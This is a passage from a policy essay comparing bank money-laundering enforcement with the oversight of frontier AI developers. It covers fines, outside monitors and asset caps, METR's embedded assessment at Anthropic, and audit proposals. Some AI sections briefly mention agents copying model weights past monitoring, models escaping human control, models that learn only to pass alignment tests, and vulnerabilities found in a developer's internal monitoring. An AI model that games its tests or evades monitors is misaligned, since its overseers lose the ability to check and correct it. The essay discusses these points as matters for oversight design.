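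The main limitation is that nobody can observe how much laundering went on, so Gao and colleagues have to infer laxity from the volume of reports. A nervous bank might also file many doubtful reports to protect itself. They reject that explanation because higher volumes predicted later violations. But a bank that expects trouble with its regulator may start filing more before the penalty arrives, which would produce the same pattern. The theory is a better guide to fines than the measurements. It implies that before raising the maximum fine, a government should ask whether the firms most likely to offend could pay it.

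### Maximum fines for AI developers

California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. From January, New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

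Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's filing (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). By the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The table uses third-quarter figures for both companies.

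| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Time to take in $1 million (California's maximum; New York's for a first violation) | About 8 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| Time to take in $3 million (New York's maximum for a later violation) | About 23 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| 3% of a year's revenue at that pace (EU) | About $2 billion | $1.2 billion |

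The European figures show where the maximum fine is heading, but today's maximum is lower because it depends on the previous year's turnover. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Adding Nolan's third-quarter figures brings the totals to about $2.6 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $33.3 billion for the same months of 2026. Three per cent of those totals is about $77 million and $1 billion, so the maximum for Anthropic will probably rise more than tenfold when the Commission can start using 2026 as the base year. Last year's revenue is a good guide to this year's at a bank, but at a company growing this fast, a fine tied to it can be far smaller than what the company gains from a violation.

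### Running the condition on a rushed release

The developer in the earlier example promises four weeks of outside testing but releases its model after two to get ahead of a competitor. Suppose the early launch earns it an extra $100 million in profit. This figure is invented but modest, equal to about 4% of two weeks' revenue at Anthropic or 7% at OpenAI.

Under California's law, the condition fails for any value of p, because even if the state caught every violation, the developer would pay $1 million to gain $100 million. A court might count several violations in one release, but it would need to find a hundred for the fines to match the gain. New York's higher maximum for later violations hardly changes the result.

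The EU's maximum fine could be enough to make the developer comply. The developer would have to think the Commission had more than about an 8% chance of catching it if the fine were $1.2 billion, or 5% if it were $2 billion. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, especially for a first offence. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, those thresholds would rise to about 83% and 50%, far more than an office that relies on requesting documents can achieve.

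In the United States, then, deterrence depends almost entirely on L. Customers might leave, investors might sell, and a court might order changes of the kind California is seeking from OpenAI. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its own filing of legal obligations, security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover. But those losses mostly follow visible harm. If the developer skips two weeks of testing and nothing goes wrong, L is probably close to zero, even though the testing rule is meant to prevent that gamble.

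To make violations less profitable, a government could fine developers by the day. New York already does this for late registration, but at $1,000 a day. In the example, each skipped day of testing is worth about $7.1 million to the developer, so a daily fine would need to exceed $7.1 million if detection were certain, or $71 million if the state caught one violation in ten. The government could also take away the profit from the violation before adding a penalty, so that the developer doesn't keep the gains even if the case takes three years to prove.

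Raising the odds of detection may be easier than raising fines that far. With a 10% chance of being caught, the developer in the example complies only if getting caught would mean a total loss of at least $1 billion. At 50%, $200 million is enough, and a court or legislature is more likely to accept a fine of that size. Putting examiners inside the company is one way to raise the odds.

The limit on what a firm can lose matters less for the leading developers than it did for the small earner above. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could pay $2 billion, though with an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, the payment would certainly matter. But a smaller developer that is borrowing heavily to catch up may have to win the race or fail, and it would lose nothing from a fine imposed after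 it had failed.

Higher fines could also backfire under current state laws by giving developers even more reason to keep the promises in their frameworks vague. Legislatures should therefore set minimum contents for the frameworks before raising fines, so that developers can't lower their expected fines by promising less.

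## Outside monitors: appointment, access, reports and release

A bank can take years to fix its compliance failures, and prosecutors do not have the staff to inspect the work. When the Justice Department settles a criminal case, it can therefore require the company to hire a monitor, an outsider who examines the company for several years and tells the authorities whether it is keeping its promises. HSBC's monitor, the best known in banking, was still reporting serious weaknesses in the last year of the bank's agreement, which ended on schedule.

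### How a monitorship works

Terms differ between settlements, but most federal monitorships follow these steps:

1. The company proposes candidates, usually three, and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and can reject them all. Officials up to the deputy attorney general's office have to approve the choice.
2. The company pays the monitor and the monitor's team of lawyers, accountants and former investigators. At a global bank the bill can reach tens of millions of dollars.
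3. The company opens its records, offices and staff to the monitor, except for legally privileged material. The monitor is not the company's lawyer and can pass on to prosecutors whatever employees say.
4. The monitor reviews the company, writes a report and recommends changes. Follow-up reviews, often yearly, check whether the company has made them.
5. The reports go to the company and the prosecutors, and sometimes to other regulators. The public does not normally see them.
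6. The term ends on a fixed date. Prosecutors can extend it if the company breaks the agreement, or end it early if they think the company no longer needs a monitor.

A monitor can't order a company to do anything, so prosecutors enforce its recommendations through the settlement. Suppose a monitor recommends that a bank's software total each customer's cash deposits across all branches every night, and the bank thinks this would cost too much. Under the usual terms, the bank must propose another way to achieve the same purpose, perhaps a weekly total. If the monitor still objects, the prosecutors consider both positions when they decide whether the bank has broken the agreement. If it has, they can pursue the criminal charges they have already filed, and the bank has usually already admitted the facts.

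This is a much stronger threat on paper than the one behind Bank of America's consent order, but its force depends on whether prosecutors are willing to put a large bank on trial.

### HSBC's five years

In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, made up of about $1.26 billion in forfeiture and $665 million in civil penalties. Prosecutors said at least $881 million of drug money had passed through its US bank, which had also broken sanctions rules. They filed criminal charges and agreed to drop them after five years if HSBC repaired its controls and kept its other promises.

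HSBC's monitor, Michael Cherkasky, was a former Manhattan prosecutor who had run the investigations firm Kroll. He started in July 2013 and reviewed the bank's business worldwide for the prosecutors, British regulators and the Federal Reserve.

The public knows the HSBC monitor's findings only second-hand. In April 2015, prosecutors gave the court a summary of his latest annual review. According to the summary, HSBC had made progress, but its culture and technology were changing too slowly, and managers in its US investment banking business had resisted critical findings from the bank's own auditors. That resistance illustrates what a monitor can add, because HSBC's written policies would have shown only that it had an audit department.

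The next review, in January 2016, was worse. HSBC disclosed in its annual report that Cherkasky had significant concerns about the pace of the work and had found possible financial crime. He questioned whether the bank would finish within the five years, and he did not certify that it was making the changes the agreement required. Early in 2017 he said the bank had made further progress but again raised concerns about weak controls and possible crime.

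The agreement expired in December 2017, and prosecutors moved to dismiss the charges. Release did not require the monitor's certification. The department had to decide whether HSBC had kept its promises, and it could consider the bank's effort, cooperation and progress. The department may have judged correctly, but outsiders cannot check its decision.

HSBC also had reason to doubt that prosecutors would ever take it to trial. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that Justice Department leaders, fearing the effect on the financial system, had overruled officials who wanted to prosecute the bank in 2012. Cherkasky continued working after 2017 because the British regulator and the Federal Reserve kept him on for a time in separate roles, but the criminal charges could no longer be used to enforce his recommendations.

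### The court fight over the report

Hubert Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania who was in a dispute with the bank, wrote to the court in 2015 asking to see the monitor's report. Judge John Gleeson, who had approved the agreement and was overseeing it, ordered the release of a redacted version in January 2016. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that releasing the report would show criminals where the bank's defences were weak and make employees speak less freely to future monitors.

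In July 2017 a federal appeals court sided with them, for a reason that had little to do with those dangers. The public has a right to see documents that help a court do its job, and the appeals court held that supervising the agreement was not the judge's job unless someone showed misconduct by the prosecutors. The report was therefore not a court document. BuzzFeed News tried again to obtain the report under freedom of information law. In 2024 another appeals court sent that case back to a lower court to examine more closely whether publication would cause harm.

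The worry about helping criminals is reasonable for some passages, such as a list of the payment types that HSBC's software could not detect. It is much weaker for a sentence saying that managers resisted their auditors. Gleeson's order would have allowed the bank to keep the list secret while releasing the sentence about managers.

### How much HSBC changed

On the four-level scale, resources improved most. According to the settlement papers, the US bank had 92 full-time AML staff in January 2010 and about 880 by May 2012. The whole group had more than 5,000 compliance staff by late 2013. But the US bank did this hiring before the settlement, and Cherkasky had barely started by late 2013, so he deserves little of the credit. The OCC's 2010 order, the Senate inquiry and the approaching criminal case are more likely causes.

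HSBC's compliance processes improved only partly. In December 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £63.9 million for weaknesses in its automated transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. Among other things, the bank had failed to test and update the settings that trigger alerts, and to check that the data entering the system were complete. HSBC did not dispute the findings. The period covers the monitor's whole term, so at least in Britain an important part of the compliance programme was still deficient when prosecutors released the bank. The monitor may well have known about this and been pressing the bank to fix it, and the authority gave HSBC credit for its large repair programme.

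Evidence on outcomes comes from the FinCEN Files, which BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in September 2020, based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports from many banks. Some of the reports concerned WCM777, a fraud that took about $80 million from investors. In October 2013, three months after Cherkasky started as monitor, HSBC's American staff reported suspicious payments to the scheme's Hong Kong accounts. HSBC was still moving the scheme's money in 2014.

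The process partly worked in this case, because staff noticed the payments and filed a report, which is what the law mainly requires. But the victims' money still left, so the outcome was a failure. This is also only one case, and the leaked reports were not a random sample, so they can't show whether HSBC handled less criminal money in 2016 than in 2010.

HSBC replied that the information was historical and predated the end of the agreement, and that it had spent years overhauling its defences in more than 60 jurisdictions. It called itself a much safer institution than in 2012. That may be true, but the information came from the period when the monitor was supposed to be changing the bank.

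How long the improvements last is unknown. As far as is publicly known, HSBC has not faced another American money-laundering case on the scale of the one in 2012, which is mildly encouraging. But a relapse can stay hidden for years, as Bank of America's violations did.

### Standard Chartered's monitor led to a second penalty

At Standard Chartered, another British bank, the monitor's findings had quick and visible consequences. In 2012 the bank paid New York's Department of Financial Services $340 million for hiding Iranian customers' involvement in dollar payments, and accepted a monitor for two years. The monitor tested the bank's software and found that it failed to flag large numbers of risky payments, many of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates.

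In August 2014 the department fined the bank another $300 million and extended the monitor's term by two years. It also made the bank stop processing dollar payments for some Hong Kong customers and get approval before opening certain new dollar accounts. That December, federal prosecutors extended their agreement with the bank by three years.

Two differences from HSBC probably matter. The fault was specific, since a test either catches a risky payment or doesn't, while a finding that culture is changing too slowly is easy to dispute. The department could also threaten the bank's New York licence, which the bank needed for its dollar business, without having to win a trial.

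The longer oversight did not clearly bring Standard Chartered into compliance. In 2019 the bank paid American and British authorities about $1.1 billion, and the federal agreement lasted until 2021. But most of the sanctions violations in the federal case dated from 2007 to 2011, before any monitor arrived, so the 2019 penalty is weak evidence of a relapse.

An earlier episode at the same bank shows how paid outsiders can become too lenient. Deloitte, an accounting firm, had reviewed Standard Chartered's payments in the mid-2000s under an agreement between the bank and its regulators. New York's department found that Deloitte had dropped a recommendation from its final report because the bank objected. In 2013 Deloitte paid $10 million and accepted a one-year ban on new consulting work at firms the department regulates. Deloitte was a consultant and not a monitor, but monitors face the same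 temptation, because companies propose the candidates and may pass over those with a reputation for harshness. Settlements usually forbid the company to hire its monitor for a year or more afterwards, but the monitor still has a reason to please other companies that might propose it for future work.

### Do monitors prevent repeat offending?

There is very little statistical evidence on whether monitors work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its deferred prosecution agreements worked. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10–20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. That figure does not separate companies that had monitors from those that didn't.

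Separating them would not settle the matter either, because prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least. Settlement dates are also misleading, because the misconduct may have happened years earlier. HSBC became a repeat offender on paper in January 2018, a month after its release, when it signed another deferred prosecution agreement over dishonest currency trading from 2010 and 2011.

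The case for monitors therefore depends on stories like these, which show that a good monitor can find problems. Whether the company then changes depends much more on who reads the report and what they do about it.

### The Justice Department now wants fewer monitors

In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, issued a memorandum that made monitors harder to impose. Prosecutors must show that the benefits outweigh the cost and burden to the business. They consider how likely a serious crime is to recur, whether a regulator already oversees the company, how good its compliance programme is, and whether it can test its own controls. When they appoint a monitor, they cap the fees, approve a budget and meet the company and the monitor together at least twice a year.

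The budget rules address a real problem, because a monitor who earns more by finding more to review has little reason to finish. The second factor is riskier, because it would have counted against appointing a monitor at HSBC, where the OCC already supervised the bank and had failed to act for years.

The division also reviewed its existing monitorships one by one. Glencore, a commodities trader that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation, said in 2025 that the department had ended its monitorship more than a year early. That September, Bloomberg reported that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange with a three-year monitor over failures to prevent money laundering, was negotiating an early end to its own monitorship. Early release can be a fair reward for a company that has fixed its compliance problems, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so because the monitors'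 reports are secret.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No court or prosecutor has imposed a monitor on a frontier AI developer. The closest thing so far is a voluntary arrangement that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and he cited the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. He named METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, as an evaluator. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage at the start of a hostile essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

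By then METR was already working inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there from 12 August to 29 October, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, a company's models could become dangerous faster than its safety tests can keep up, and Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this.

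METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as it did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, but says this is very uncertain.

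Most of the rest of the case is secret because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and tell readers when a conclusion rested on redacted material. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR saw but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a sceptic would need to dispute the conclusion.

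Anthropic also dropped one planned check halfway through, in which METR would have examined how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have provided a number against which to test any claim that the company puts a lot of effort into safety. At a bank under a deferred prosecution agreement, the monitor would report such a refusal to the prosecutors, who could treat it as a breach.

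### What METR said about the August risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and its access to the private version as well as the public one was clearly useful. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

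The estimate of 1.97 was too uncertain to support a confident "not yet", though the public sentence was not exactly false. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the problem. Bank monitors and examiners look for the same kind of discrepancy when they compare what managers tell the board with what the staff wrote.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in her own reading of her colleagues' work, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

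Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Its framework applies the threshold to acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic relied on expected acceleration, basing its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore reached much the same conclusion as its critics without conceding that the August report was wrong. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but the risk of investor lawsuits over misleading statements in the filing may have mattered as much.

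METR had already criticized Anthropic in May 2026, when it found that the company's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions (METR, 2026). METR probably would not have written this if its role were only for show.

### METR compared with a bank monitor

| | HSBC's monitor | METR at Anthropic |
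|---|---|---|
| Who appointed them | Prosecutors, under the settlement | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays | The bank | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Length | Four and a half years under the agreement | Eleven weeks for the assessment, with wider access since October |
| Why the company gives access | The settlement requires it | The company chooses to |
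| Who can read everything | US prosecutors, and regulators in the US and Britain | METR and Anthropic |
| What the public gets | Short second-hand summaries | METR's conclusions and part of the evidence |
| What follows if the company ignores a finding | Prosecutors can extend the agreement or pursue the charges | METR can say so publicly |

METR does better than Cherkasky on two rows of the table. It takes no payment from the company it assesses, whereas the bank Cherkasky monitored paid him. The public has also seen more of METR's findings after a few weeks than it has of Cherkasky's after a decade.

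It is much weaker on appointment and consequences. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He is right about authority, and METR more or less concedes the point when it notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions. Anthropic has already refused one evaluator, declining in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

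Gyges points out that METR shares a building with some AI company staff, that its people have social ties to them, and that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These ties weaken METR's independence, though they would be hard to avoid while so few people understand how frontier models are built. A flat ban on such ties might leave only evaluators who know too little to judge the answers they get.

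The complaint about staff is partly out of date. METR's *Updates* record funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in October. Six is still well below the 15 to 20 people that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

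The most serious gap is that, as far as anyone knows, no public official has seen the evidence. HSBC's report was secret, but prosecutors and regulators read all of it. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, says Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make those conclusions hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), replying the same day under the same title, asked again for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

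Byrne's second request is hard to argue against. Anthropic says it made the redactions because publication would help competitors, but a confidential copy for officials would not do that unless it leaked. Banks give examiners this kind of material every week. A parliamentary committee is less secure than a supervisor's office, but that is a reason to create a proper official reader rather than go without one.

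### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Legislators have considered compulsory audits but have so far mostly decided against them. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the final law left this out. Another 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to be audited, but they could have chosen the most lenient certifier, and the protection might have removed the fear of lawsuits, which is now among the main deterrents.

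In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short review that relies largely on what the company supplies, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. METR's early work was near the bottom of this scale. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

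GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessments from inside the company, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for escalating serious findings. The assessments would start with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents may access, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend.

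Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing the work around claims made by the developer. The developer states, for instance, that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy model weights, and the evaluators try to disprove that claim. This resembles how a consultant validates a bank's fixes, and it avoids vague verdicts on whether a company is "safe". Apollo, which itself evaluates models, also warns that the evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

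In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of this is premature. She says companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned only to do well on tests. Auditors would therefore be certifying their own opinions. She favors publishing the evidence first, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

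Her objection is strong for alignment and for forecasts of research speed, where even METR and Anthropic's researchers interpret the same data differently. It is much weaker for ordinary controls, where testers can recognize faults without a theory of alignment. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, run with the research group Redwood, also found several.

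### A monitor after a settlement with an AI developer

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to the first real test of an outside monitor at an AI developer. A court-approved settlement could include a monitor while avoiding the main weaknesses of bank monitorships.

The attorney general should choose the monitor from a public list. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but not propose candidates, and would pay for the monitor through an account the state controls. The monitor would begin with what outsiders can already test, such as containment and the handling of alerts.

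The full report would go to the attorney general and to a small technical staff with secure facilities. The developer could ask for redactions in the public version, but an official or a judge would decide on them, based on whether publishing each passage would help an attacker or a competitor. The public version should list what had to be left out, as METR does. HSBC's customers would have learned a good deal from such a list.

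Each recommendation would need a deadline and a default consequence for missing it. As in the hypothetical repair order, AI agents could lose outside network access if the developer neither made a repair on time nor persuaded the attorney general that another remedy was as good. The agents would regain access only when the monitor certified the repair, so the developer would need the monitor's certificate, whereas HSBC could do without one. Unlike a conviction of HSBC, the suspension would not threaten the whole company.

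## Limits on growth and extra capital: making relief depend on repair

Prosecutors released HSBC on schedule even though its monitor had not certified its controls. A growth limit instead stays in force until the regulator accepts that the bank has made specified repairs. The main kind is an asset cap, an order forbidding a bank to grow beyond a set size. In a milder version, the regulator requires extra capital, which makes shareholders fund more of the bank until it finishes the repairs.

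Unlike the cost of a fine, the cost of a cap depends on how much the bank wanted to grow and how long the repair takes. If growth would have been steady, the total profit a bank loses is roughly

½ × r × g × t²

where r is the yearly return on assets, g is the growth in dollars that the bank gives up each year, and t is the number of years under the cap. A bank that would have added $5 billion of assets a year and earned 1% on them loses about $25 million in the first year and $400 million over four years. Taking four times as long costs it sixteen times as much. A bank with no plans to grow loses nothing.

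The formula also shows a weakness. A cap costs little at the start, which is when managers decide how seriously to take the repair.

### Wells Fargo's eight-year order

The best-known growth cap, on Wells Fargo, was a response mainly to consumer abuses and had little to do with money laundering. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the bank charged drivers for insurance they didn't need. The case is still the longest test of a growth cap. The bank's underlying fault was that it grew faster than its controls, and the OCC later found the same fault at a bank used by launderers.

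The Federal Reserve had already tried confidential pressure on Wells Fargo without success. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, describes the supervisory letters the Fed sent from 2013 to 2017. In October 2016, the bank's chief risk officer told the board that, given the weaknesses examiners had found, growth through new products or mergers should not be a current focus. In May 2017, the bank's wholesale division told investors that driving growth was the second of its five priorities.

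On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, which the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) put at $1.95 trillion. The bank could go on taking deposits and making loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), and it agreed to replace four directors. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018) sets out the route to release:

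1. The bank writes plans for better board oversight and risk management, and the Federal Reserve accepts them.
2. The bank adopts the plans and carries them out.
3. Outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve review the improvements. If the review satisfies officials, they can lift the cap.
4. The bank makes the changes part of its normal business and goes through a second outside review before the rest of the order can end.

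The order measured assets as an average over two quarters, so the bank couldn't comply by shrinking for a day at the end of each quarter.

Wells Fargo expected the Federal Reserve to lift the limit on its growth within months. The first outside review was due by 30 September 2018, a date the bank had requested. But the Federal Reserve rejected the bank's first plans as "materially incomplete" in May 2018 and its second set in March 2019.

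The cap itself seems to have caused some of this haste. The committee's staff obtained emails and meeting notes in which the bank's own auditors warned that its timetable left too little time to test the repairs. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, proposed asking for an extension, partly so that the incoming chief risk officer could review the plans and would be less likely to recommend "any fundamental changes". By January 2019 Federal Reserve staff thought managers were shaping the repairs around getting the cap lifted by the end of the year. That April the same risk officer passed on a warning that "corners are being cut".

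Sloan resigned in March 2019, and Charlie Scharf, an outsider, took over that October. The Federal Reserve accepted the bank's plan only in February 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported that the bank still had to carry it out and then pass a review lasting months. Meanwhile, other regulators kept finding problems. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* lists a $250 million fine in September 2021 and a $3.7 billion consumer settlement in December 2022. In September 2024, more than six years into the cap, the OCC announced an agreement with the bank over weak anti-money-laundering controls. A cap imposed over consumer abuses evidently hadn't prompted the bank to fix all its other problems.

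The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after the outside review and its own assessment, but left the rest of the order in place (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the order on 5 March 2026, once the bank had completed the second review and shown that its risk management worked, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Keeping part of the order in force for nine months after lifting the cap was a sensible precaution, because officials could watch the bank start to grow again. It is too early to say whether the repairs will last.

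### What the cap cost Wells Fargo

While Wells Fargo did not grow, the assets of the other large US banks rose by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. If Wells Fargo had grown as much as the slowest of them, it would have held about $361 billion more in assets by early 2025. At an assumed return of 1%, that is about $3.6 billion a year in lost profit by then.

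If the growth had been steady, the loss over seven and a quarter years would total about $13 billion. For comparison, National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs* puts the bank's penalties, settlements and customer compensation since 2016 at more than $5 billion. According to the same article, Bank of America and Citigroup each grew by 44%. If Wells Fargo had matched them, it would have had about $858 billion more in assets, and the estimated yearly loss would rise to $8.6 billion.

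These figures are rough, partly because the scandals might have slowed the bank's growth anyway. Lost profit also overstates shareholders' loss, because they would have had to put up more capital to support a larger bank. But other estimates are of a similar size. In 2018 the bank expected the cap to reduce that year's profit by $300–400 million after tax (finanzen.at carries its statement), compared with about $250 million for the first year under the slowest-rival assumption. *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (InvestmentNews, 2020) reported that Bloomberg estimated the loss at $4 billion by August 2020, assuming the bank would have kept pace with competitors.

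By the slowest-rival estimate, a month under the cap cost about $40 million one year after the cap began and about $300 million by early 2025. The financial reason to finish repairs a month sooner was therefore much stronger for a chief executive in 2025 than it had been for Sloan in 2019.

Wells Fargo also adapted to the cap by holding less cash and making more short-term loans backed by securities, according to *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. It turned away deposits from large institutions to leave room for ordinary customers. It also sold its student loans and asset management business, though Scharf said the cap was not the reason for the sales. The cap hurt some customers, as the bank struggled to meet companies' demand for loans early in the pandemic.

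### TD's cap tightens if the bank is late

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group, is the direct test case for money laundering. In 2013 US authorities fined it $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious transactions in a Florida investment fraud. The fine did not fix its monitoring. Prosecutors later found that the bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, and that executives had insisted on keeping budgets flat. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

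In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. The group's penalties totaled more than $3 billion, about 80 times the 2013 fine. The OCC (2024) announced its $450 million share alongside a limit on growth. Hsu, then the OCC's acting head, had promised to consider such limits when banks failed to fix known problems on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

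The order begins from the finding that TD had pursued growth without an adequate AML programme. It limits the group's two US banks to their combined assets on 30 September 2024, which TD Bank Group (2024) gives as $434 billion. The OCC improved on the Wells Fargo order in several ways:

- If TD misses the deadline in its approved repair plan, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. Two full cuts would take it from $434 billion to about $375 billion.
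- The cap lasts until TD has complied with every article that requires action and the OCC ends the order. At Wells Fargo the cap could come off first.
- Before each dividend or share buyback, the board must certify that the repairs have enough money and staff, and must explain its figures.
- TD needs the OCC's agreement to open a branch, enter a market or add a product with a medium or high laundering risk.

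The cuts are discretionary, so they will hurry the bank only if it believes officials would order them. The cap also does not cover TD Securities or the Canadian business, so the group can grow there. And TD planned from the start to adjust its US balance sheet to make room for customers. A bank that sells $40 billion of bonds can make $40 billion of new loans without getting closer to the cap.

TD also accepted a monitor, for three years under its deal with prosecutors and four under its settlement with FinCEN. In December 2026 the group said it had spent $561 million on its US repairs that year and expected to spend $350–400 million the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Its chief executive, Raymond Chun, expects managers to complete their repairs in 2027 and says work is shifting towards validation.

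The lower budget may mean that TD has built most of its new systems. But the group is also cutting costs elsewhere and has beaten its savings target by almost 90%. Since the bank's failures grew out of flat budgets, these cuts give the OCC good reason to read the dividend certificates closely. Even after TD completes the repairs, the cap will stay at least until the OCC agrees that the bank complies.

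Bank of America, whose order had no asset cap, had completed few of the significant steps after almost 22 months. TD reports better progress after 26 months, but that is its own account. TD also has a monitor and a criminal conviction, so the cap alone may not explain any difference.

### Relief in stages in Australia and a customer limit in Germany

Australia used extra capital to similar effect. In 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, sued Commonwealth Bank over money-laundering failures, including more than 53,000 late reports of large cash deposits. Banking Day lists this case among several failures that led to an official inquiry into the bank. The inquiry found that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", and in May 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) raised the bank's capital requirement by A$1 billion.

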